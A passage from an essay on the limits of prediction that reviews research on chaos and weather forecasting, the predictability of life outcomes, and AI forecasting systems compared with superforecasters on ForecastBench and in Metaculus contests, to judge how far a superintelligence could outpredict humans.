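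Vonich and Hakim answer that their tuned forecasts followed the real weather, not another run of GraphCast. If small errors destroyed all trace of the starting state within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for four weeks. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the networks' slow error growth would be realistic.

But tuning with hindsight can fit almost anything if there are enough numbers to adjust, and a starting state contains 10.8 million. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and tuned GraphCast itself to each of 36 stretches of weather. Adjusting 90,112 numbers, about a quarter of a percent of GraphCast's size, reduced the ten-day error by 86%. Adjusting just 1,536 reduced it by 71%. The tuned networks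 matched the weather about as well as the tuned starting states had, so a close match does not show that tuning has found the true starting state.

They also tried tuning both at once, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts too. The tuned starting state alone then reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without this check, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. Even the smaller gains might partly reflect faults shared by both networks. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer limit, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting.

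The evidence still favours a limit of about two weeks for predicting large weather systems, though all estimates rely on models. Selz and Craig trust conventional models more than neural networks on this question, because the networks disagree with one another and behave in physically inconsistent ways. If the limit is nearer 30 days, a superintelligence would have much more room to outperform human forecasters, but it would have to find the right starting states without knowing how the weather later developed.

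None of this makes AI forecasts less useful now. Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match* that measurement errors are still so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters. Selz and Craig estimate that it dominates only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. AI and physics-based models agree better when disturbances are larger. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) found that disturbances designed to throw a cyclone forecast off course grew in much the same way in both kinds of model.

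### Paths and averages

Chaos limits forecasts of the particular path a system will take, such as which days will be stormy, but it usually leaves averages predictable. From past records, we can tell how often it rains in a given town in June, but not whether it will rain there on 10 June next year. For a day beyond the forecast horizon, a superintelligence could do no better than the historical average unless something that changes more slowly than the weather, such as ocean temperature, shifted the odds. Averaging many forecasts also helps, and Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 estimate that it extends forecasting skill to about 23 days.

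For some chaotic systems, even the long-run odds may be impossible to predict. Heninger and Johnson describe systems that can settle into one of several long-run patterns depending on how they start, and others whose averages drift unpredictably. They also note that some statistical patterns in chaos are hard to find, so a superintelligence might discover ones that people have missed.

The limit also applies only past the horizon, which varies enormously from system to system. Tiny errors can scramble the pattern of individual clouds within 6 to 12 hours, while large pressure systems stay predictable for days. The Solar System is chaotic too, but errors in the positions of the inner planets grow only about tenfold every ten million years, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

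## Long plans and social outcomes

Physicists can estimate how far ahead the weather and the motions of the planets are predictable because they know the equations that govern them. Nobody has comparable equations for companies, governments or individual lives, so nobody can calculate a similar limit for them. Researchers have had to argue from analogy or measure how well people and machines predict these outcomes in practice.

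### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman start from an analogy with the weather. Forecasting further ahead takes more skill and data, but the events themselves also become more uncertain. At some distance, even the best forecaster can do no better than a simple rule that anyone can follow, such as assuming the long-run average. Barak and Edelman see the same pattern in economic forecasting, and they quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on moderately difficult questions. Extra effort adds little when a rule of thumb is already nearly right, or when even elaborate statistics can't beat guessing.

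If this is right, a superintelligence would have a much larger lead in some jobs than in others. Engineers can test a bridge design before construction, but it takes years before anyone can be confident that a chief executive's strategy was good. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to far outdo a human engineer without AI tools, but an AI chief executive to have little or no lead over a human one.

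Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two competing firms. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both firms have AI's short-range skills, so the AI-run firm can win only through better strategy, and they doubt that its strategy would be much better. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has worked out an answer to every possible reply, but in business, uncertainty builds up along every branch of such a plan.

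Some arithmetic helps to test the argument. Suppose a plan works only if all of its $n$ steps go as predicted. A person predicts each step correctly with probability 0.8, and a superintelligence with probability 0.9. The superintelligence's lead in the chance of success is

$$0.9^n - 0.8^n,$$

which is 10 percentage points for one step, 27 for six, 11 for twenty and 1.5 for forty. The lead does vanish in the end, but it grows first, and at twenty steps it is still slightly larger than at one. By then the superintelligence succeeds 12% of the time and the person 1%. So even if Barak and Edelman are right that the lead must eventually shrink, running a company might not be long or uncertain enough for that to happen.

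AI Impacts also objects that good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can be hard to find and use, so reaching the best possible performance may take as much skill at long range as at short range, though each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit. It concludes that the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than people expect, but that Barak and Edelman have not shown it to be close to zero.

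In the comments on the essay, a reader and Barak debated the analogy with weather, though neither offered measurements. The reader argued that weather keeps returning to the same averages, so the effects of any early difference are eventually lost, whereas wealth and technology accumulate and are still far from any physical limit, so an early lead can last. Barak replied that a simple rule can follow such trends well enough, and that the rest is noise, which causes larger errors in complicated rules than in simple ones. The reader answered that fast processes steer slower ones, so an agent can start from the slow changes it wants and work back to the fast ones that would bring them about.

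### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman cite data from Dal Bó and colleagues' study of Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. The table gives the average cognitive score and average yearly earnings for several occupations. Scores are in standard deviations above the mean for all the men tested.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
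| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |

Politicians and chief executives make longer-range decisions than doctors and lawyers and mostly earn more, yet they have lower cognitive scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean.

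But leaders need other qualities too, and selecting people for those lowers their average score on any one test. Suppose success depends equally on $k$ independent traits, including intelligence. People whose combined score is $z$ standard deviations above the mean are, on average, only $z/\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations above it on each trait. With twelve traits, people three standard deviations above the mean overall would average 0.87 standard deviations above it in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for chief executives of large companies. So these scores are consistent with intelligence mattering as much as any other trait. AI Impacts makes a similar point about charisma. Medical schools, by contrast, select students largely by their grades, which would raise doctors' scores whether their decisions were short-term or long-term.

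The scores also cover only the narrow range of human ability. In the twelve-trait example, an agent with intelligence 20 standard deviations above the mean, but average on the other eleven traits, would have a combined score of 5.8, which only about one person in 250 million would match. This assumes that each extra unit of intelligence adds the same benefit, which Barak and Edelman doubt. Tests of Swedish men cannot settle whether that assumption holds.

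Pay is a poor guide to how much skill matters in a job. In a company with yearly sales of 10 billion kronor, a decision that adds 1% to sales brings in 100 million, so the owners may pay a great deal for a slightly better decision-maker. Barak and Edelman argue that if cleverer chief executives did much better, companies that pay so much would already have hired them. However, there may be too few candidates. Someone who is three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and in the top 5% on each of two other, independent traits is one person in about 300,000. Sweden has roughly three million men of working age, so about ten of them would qualify.

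The same table contains some evidence on the other side. Among chief executives, average scores rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85, and so does pay. Large companies may choose cleverer people because cleverness helps, though they may just prefer candidates with better degrees.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that leadership talent carries over between settings, and point out that Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but not at NeXT, another computer company he led. A commenter replied that research has found that some chief executives are consistently better than others. One failure is also weak evidence, because luck affects every company.

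### Plans that change along the way

Most people who pursue distant goals change their plans as they go, which takes much less foresight than following a plan that works only if every step goes as predicted. Suppose a firm has a target to reach in 100 months, and chance events push it off course each month by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the firm never adjusts, its final error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If it corrects its course every month, the standard deviation is only 1, and the firm never has to forecast more than a month ahead.

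So a distant outcome can be achievable even when it is impossible to forecast from the start. Humans can correct their course too, so correction alone gives a superintelligence no advantage. Its advantage would come from predicting and acting better over the next month, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at such short-range work. They would reply that the human chief executive has AI tools for that work as well.

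Whether those tools are enough depends partly on whether people can specify what the AI should do next. One commenter imagined humans defending their computers against a long-term AI and asked how they would define "preventing a hack" precisely enough to make it a tool's goal. Barak answered that security researchers already catalogue and score software weaknesses, so people can check whether a tool has found one. Most fields have no such catalogue. Barak also proposed calling a strategy purely long-term only if no combination of early measures, such as revenue or market share, can explain why it is good. If few valuable strategies fit that definition, people with good tools could keep up with a long-term AI.

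Correction doesn't help when a decision can't be undone. A government that starts a war, or a company that builds a nuclear power station, commits itself for years based on a long-range forecast. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for decisions like these.

Long-term planning is also hard to learn. Barak and Edelman consider a system that is rewarded only at the end of a task, where any step may lead to a dead end. If each step has a 1% chance of doing so, 37% of attempts finish a 100-step task, but only about 0.004% finish a 1,000-step task. The same problem limits human executives, who see only a few ten-year strategies through in a career.

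### Predicting children's lives

Researchers have directly measured how predictable some social outcomes are. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used the same data to predict the same six outcomes. The data came from a study of more than 4,000 families with children born in large American cities around 2000. By the time the children were nine, interviewers had collected about 13,000 variables by testing the children's vocabulary, visiting their homes, and speaking to them, their parents and their teachers.

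The teams had to predict each child's school grades and perseverance at 15, whether the household would suffer material hardship or eviction, and whether a parent would lose a job or join a training programme. The organisers withheld the answers for some families and scored every team on those. An $R^2$ score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average for everyone.

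*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.19 is a small improvement over guessing the average for every child. The score is based on squared errors, so the typical error was still $\sqrt{1 - 0.19} = 0.90$ times as large as with that guess.

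The winning models were also only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik recalled being "really, really surprised" by the results. He doubted that a 13,001st variable would make a big difference, but said he didn't know what effect data on a million times more families would have.

Prediction errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so the teams tended to be wrong about the same children. They may have reached the limit of what could be predicted from the data. But agreement can also come from a shared weakness, as with language models that share most of their avoidable errors. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three explanations that researchers have discussed: social scientists may understand child development poorly, the outcomes may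 be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few to learn from.

### Why the predictions failed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. The main interviewer did not know which children these were.

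They split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts. If $Y$ is the child's grade average, $X$ everything recorded about the child, and $f(X)$ the prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the variation in outcomes among children with identical records. No method can reduce it while the records stay the same. The second, which Lundberg and colleagues call *learning error*, is the error added by misjudging the average outcome for such children. The bent coin's Brier score splits in the same way.

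The interviews revealed several reasons why children with similar records ended up with different grades. The best model predicted that a girl the researchers call Bella would have a grade average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, but she got 1.50. After the last records used for the prediction were collected, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles got 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs.

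In other cases the relevant facts already existed when the children were nine, but the study had not recorded them well. Lola got 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents had helped her get into a better school. Hennessey got 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. At nine, she had said that she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest answer available, so the survey could not record how bad the relationship was.

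Lundberg and colleagues call the first term *irreducible error*, but it is irreducible only for someone limited to these records. A superintelligence that knew about Lola's neighbour could have made a better prediction. With medical records it might have seen that Bella's father was at risk, though when Charles was nine it could hardly have known that he would be studying in the basement years later. Each child seemed to need a different extra question, and the interviews suggested no short list that would have helped with most of them.

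A superintelligence with the same records as everyone else could remove only the learning error. Nobody knows how large that error is, but it could be considerable, because the teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, a model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Knowledge from outside the data could make up for the small sample, but Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that anyone has such knowledge yet. The Challenge therefore shows that standard methods predict grades poorly from these data, but not how much of the remaining 81% of the variation a superintelligence could predict from them.

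Simulating each child in full detail might not help much either. AI Impacts argues that some networks of neurons are chaotic and small differences in them grow large in less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. Rules of thumb about people might then predict better than a detailed simulation, just as long-run averages predict better than detailed weather models beyond the prediction horizon. Such chaos affects particular thoughts and actions more than a term's grades, which reflect many days of work and more stable habits.

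### Hundreds of outcomes

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

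Some outcomes were much more predictable, with scores of 0.63 for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But complicated models rarely predicted much better than simple formulas. For the median outcome, they improved on a formula with a single variable by only 0.01. For height, Cantrell and colleagues found that a formula with two variables, the child's sex and height ranking at age nine, predicted almost as well as the complicated models, which had done far better than the single-variable formula.

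Measures that combined several answers were more predictable than single answers (median 0.06 against 0.02), probably because random variation in the answers partly cancels out. Outcomes about parents were more predictable than outcomes about teenagers. Cantrell and colleagues suggest that adults' lives may be more stable, though they can't rule out other differences between the two sets of questions.

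These results come closer to separating learning error from missing information. The selection procedure could choose the one-variable formula, yet for 31% of outcomes it picked a model that did worse. A procedure that always chose the best available model would not do worse than the formula on average, so some of the error came from having too few families to tell good models from bad ones. Cantrell and colleagues used data from only half of the available families, keeping the rest for a final check. They also left out newer methods, such as neural networks first trained on many other tables of data, so it is still unknown whether those would do better.

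Data on more people doesn't always make up for less useful information about each person. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues that tried to predict who in the Netherlands would have or adopt a child. A small survey gave better predictions than official records covering far more people, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A superintelligence limited to the official records would have to infer these intentions from jobs, addresses and family histories, while a person with the survey could read the answers.

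### Viral posts and world politics

In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to measure a limit on prediction more directly. They predicted how widely Twitter posts would spread, using a huge amount of data on the posts, the people who wrote them and how widely their earlier posts had spread. Their best models explained less than half of the variation.

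To find out how much better anyone could do, Martin and colleagues simulated the spread of posts on an artificial network, where they knew everything that affected the outcome. Predictions could be very accurate in principle, but only if the posts were about equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Slight errors in judging a post's appeal made its spread much harder to predict, because small early differences in who shares a post can lead to very different totals. They concluded that the realistic limit on accuracy was not far above what their models had achieved.

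The simulation is better evidence of a ceiling than the Challenge because it shows how errors would arise even for a forecaster with excellent data. But the ceiling comes from a simplified model and applies to predictions made before a post begins to spread. A forecaster who could watch the first hour of sharing would have an easier task.

Tetlock studied a wider range of events and longer periods. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average, the experts were only slightly more accurate than chance. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance as their forecasts reached about five years ahead.

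A decline in expert accuracy doesn't establish a limit for every forecaster. Simple statistical formulas that extrapolated past trends beat Tetlock's experts, so more accurate forecasts were possible even without a superintelligence. The formulas' success also fits Barak and Edelman's view that simple rules are hard to beat at long range, because the experts' extra knowledge had not made them more accurate than a mechanical projection.

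How fast accuracy declines also depends on the subject. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than experts in other fields did, but they had no advantage in predicting border changes. A country needs years to build a nuclear weapon and may leave signs of its intentions, whereas a border can change suddenly when a government collapses. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell faster on the subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

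## AI forecasters against the best human forecasters

Tetlock also identified a small group who forecast world events much more accurately than specialists, so specialists are a low standard for how well people can forecast. These *superforecasters* have a record of placing among the most accurate entrants in forecasting tournaments. If they are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, a superintelligence would have little room to do better. AI forecasters have recently become good enough to test whether superforecasters are near that limit.

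### A prediction and a reply

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this to hold particularly for teams, especially those with simple automated tools.

They argue that the main weakness of human thinking is its slowness. This matters in chess, where machines win by calculating quickly, but in few other tasks. In forecasting, they think most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events, so a faster or cleverer forecaster could not remove it. They leave open how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

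The AI Futures Project replies that people have always been bad at recognising the ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Someone writing in 1980 would have placed it at the level of professional pundits, in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters, and in 2020 at the level of superforecaster teams without special software. Each time, someone later did better. The AI Futures Project also argues that there is no reason evolution on the African savanna would have given humans the best possible Brier score.

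This history is a good reason to doubt that today's record is the limit, but it doesn't show how much improvement is left. Sprinting records keep falling too, and nobody expects a person to run 100 metres in two seconds. The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting may not have much room for improvement, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a favourable example.

Disagreement among forecasters is more direct evidence of room for improvement. The AI Futures Project points out that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower and another quarter put it at 40% or higher. Whatever the best estimate from the available information is, at least one of these groups must be 12 percentage points or more away from it. So some forecasters could do better even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, further observation won't resolve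 most of the uncertainty about nuclear war. A team can still do well by averaging its members' estimates, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction emphasises teams.

### What a Brier score contains

Most of the contests between people and AI use the Brier score or something similar. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions. She gives a 90% chance to 40 events, of which 28 happen, and a 10% chance to the other 60, of which 12 happen. Each time she is on the right side, her squared error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and each time she is on the wrong side it is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. She is right 76 times and wrong 24 times, so her Brier score is

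$$\frac{76 \times 0.01 + 24 \times 0.81}{100} = 0.202.$$

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. If $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts state the probability $f_k$, a share $o_k$ of those events happen, and a share $\bar o$ of all the events happen, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o\,(1-\bar o).$$

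The first term is the *calibration* error. Events this forecaster gave a 90% chance happened only 70% of the time, and events she gave a 10% chance happened 20% of the time, which adds 0.022 to her score. The second term is the *resolution*, which measures how well she separated likely events from unlikely ones and lowers her score by 0.060. The last term is the *uncertainty*, which depends only on how often events of this kind happen. Here 40% happened, so the uncertainty is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, and her score is $0.022 - 0.060 + 0.24 = 0.202$.

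Calibration alone is easy to achieve. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of New York, where it rains or snows on about 121 days a year. Someone who forecasts a 33% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts have no resolution and so are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

The uncertainty term is the score of someone who knows how often events happen but can't tell one event from another. It differs from irreducible uncertainty because better forecasters can beat that score by increasing their resolution. Perfect foresight would raise the resolution to 0.24 and bring the score down to zero. The irreducible part is whatever remains at the highest resolution anyone could achieve, and we can't calculate that maximum from the decomposition.

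Calibration errors are also easy to correct. The forecaster in the example could learn from her record to say 70% instead of 90% and 20% instead of 10%, which would improve her score to 0.18 without any new insight into the events. AI forecasters often need the opposite correction, because language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes models that give about 60% when the true chance is 85%, which adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier score. A simple formula that pushes forecasts away from 50% removes much of this error. People could use such a formula too, and it would count as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's simple automated tools. An AI would therefore need better resolution to refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction convincingly.

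### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI systems forecast future events. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are *market questions* from forecasting sites, including prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 36 cents, the price implies that the event has about a 36% chance of happening.

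ForecastBench's human standard is the median forecast on each question from 39 superforecasters, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty. To do this for market questions on the main leaderboard, they subtract the Brier score of the market price.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one observed in about 41% of such tests. The figure was about 15%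 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The Institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because they often concern unusual events with no long series of data to extrapolate. On a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

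Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. The Institute said that its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable as time passes. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but several of its criticisms are sound. The superforecasters had few chances to update their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams had consistently outperformed individuals in an earlier randomised trial. ForecastBench therefore doesn't test the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about teams.

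Good Judgment also doubted that the market questions require much judgement. Examples in the Institute's footnotes included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a report in which many forecasters said AI does well on sports, weather and finance but struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. That would matter here because the prediction is about geopolitics.

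Good Judgment argues that superforecasters still have an edge, citing a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s.

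One such success is weak evidence. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters beat it by only $0.08^2 = 0.0064$ on the Brier score. If the cut had not happened, they would have done worse than the market by $1 - 0.92^2 \approx 0.154$, enough to cancel the gains from 24 such successes.

### Copying the market

Good Judgment's most serious objection was that a system could rank highly by repeating market prices, without being able to forecast anything on its own. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, and an earlier analysis had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

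*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer, measured how much the prices help, using baseline models that ForecastBench's organisers had run with and without them. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, these models typically scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

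Dominus then compared 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI entries, with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, with enough forecasters, some with no real edge will beat the market by luck.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017. About 90 forecasters were not clearly worse than the market, and even if none of them were truly better, about two would look better by chance. But the leads held by Cassi's system and the superforecasters had attracted attention before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them separately. Tested that way, each lead would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

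The analysis set a slightly harder test than it appears to, because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, while ForecastBench supplied a price from ten days earlier. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so some forecasters who scored worse than the newer price may have matched the one they saw. Even so, three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

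ForecastBench also leaves little room to beat the market, so a large difference in skill can look small. On about half the market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If a market correctly gives an event a 97% chance, its expected Brier score is $0.97 \times 0.03 = 0.029$, so even a forecaster who knew the outcome could beat it by only 0.029 on average.

Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster, which gives some evidence that AI can do more than copy. Several AI agents independently search the news and make forecasts. Another agent looks into their disagreements and combines their forecasts, and a formula then corrects the result for hedging.

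On ForecastBench's original questions, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters and 0.1451 for the public. The gap between the AI and the superforecasters is too small to show which is better. On the 76 questions that came from markets, the market price alone scored 0.096. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 without seeing the price and 0.075 with it, so it had useful information that the price didn't contain.

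These tests used events that had already happened, so searches could turn up information about the outcomes. An agent forecasting a share price from the standpoint of last July might find an article that gives the December price. Alur and colleagues tried to block such information, but estimated that about 1.65% of search results still contained some.

The researchers also built a harder test of 1,610 forecasts on politics, economics and technology, all from actively traded markets. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258 and the market scored 0.1106, where lower is better. However, combining the AI's forecasts with the market's gave a better score than the market alone. The market had not reached the ceiling on accuracy, because the AI's forecasts contained useful information that the market's lacked.

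### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. Its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer new questions each season. They can see and discuss each other's forecasts, so they work more like a team than ForecastBench's superforecasters did. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the AI systems, called bots. It chooses the ten best bots by their results on other questions, to avoid favouring bots that were merely lucky against the Pros. It then combines each side's forecasts.

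On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{q_{\text{bots}}}{q_{\text{Pros}}},$$

where each $q$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well. If the bots gave 60% to the correct answer and the Pros gave 75%, the bots' score on that question is −22.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average scores. The last column of the table converts each average into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the correct answer.

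| Season | Bot team's score | Shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

In July 2026, Good Judgment still cited Metaculus as saying that the Pros had won every contest by a large margin. That claim was out of date by September, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results. The Pros' lead was even smaller in the summer. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 93% of the time.

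These results come closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than ForecastBench does, because the human forecasts are recent and the humans can work together. The prediction has held so far, since the bots have not beaten the Pros. But the bots have caught up quickly, and it would be hard to argue that they cannot go on to beat the Pros.

Individually, people still rank slightly higher than bots. In the summer contest, four of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros, apparently because the weaker bots added more error than useful information.

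Some human forecasters have changed their minds about AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best people on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not compete. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for both people and bots. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict tests.

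### At the ceiling or passing through?

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters within about six months. Matching them would not show whether AI can surpass them. If the best people are already at the limit of what can be predicted, AI accuracy would level off there, but if they are not, AI would soon move ahead as its accuracy kept rising.

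The data don't show whether the bots' progress is levelling off. The bots had gained almost 19 points over the previous year, then gained only one between spring and summer. Wilson's figures imply a standard error of nearly four points on that last change, so the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about eight points to a loss of about six. The summer gap between the bots and the human forecasters has a standard error of about three points, and detecting a steady two-point lead for either side would take roughly ten times as many questions.

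A score that compares bots with Pros can also stay near zero while both improve well past the old human level, if better AI helps the Pros as much as it helps the bots. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. Comparing AI with people who don't use it would measure something different. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about people limited to simple automated tools, which probably don't include frontier AI models.

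There is a way to find room for improvement without waiting for AI to win. If two forecasters give probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then the squared error of their average is

$$\left(\frac{q_1+q_2}{2}-x\right)^2 = \frac{(q_1-x)^2+(q_2-x)^2}{2} - \frac{(q_1-q_2)^2}{4}.$$

Averaging two forecasts therefore always scores better than the mean of the two forecasters' scores, unless the forecasters agree. Suppose a human team and an AI team have equal Brier scores but typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would improve on both scores by $0.2^2/4 = 0.01$, so neither team can be at the ceiling. The Bridgewater result shows that market prices aren't at the ceiling either. Teams that agree may still be below the ceiling, because they may share the same errors.

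AI forecasters are unlikely to have reached their own limit, because they still make errors that could be fixed. De Neufville reports that some agents can't read web pages that people read easily, and that they sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make. If bots are level with the Pros despite these errors, fixing them should put the bots ahead, though perhaps only slightly if the errors are rare.

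### The case for a plateau

The best evidence that forecasting has little room left to improve comes from Goel and colleagues, who compared prediction markets with very simple methods on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Traders have a strong incentive to use all the information they can find, so one might expect markets to be far more accurate than a formula anyone could calculate by hand.

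For football, the formula used only the home advantage and each team's record over its last 16 games. If $R_A$ is the home team's share of wins and $R_B$ the visitors', the home team's chance of winning is

$$0.58 + \frac{R_A - R_B}{2}.$$

A home team that had won 12 of its last 16 games would have a 70.5% chance of beating visitors that had won 8 of their last 16.

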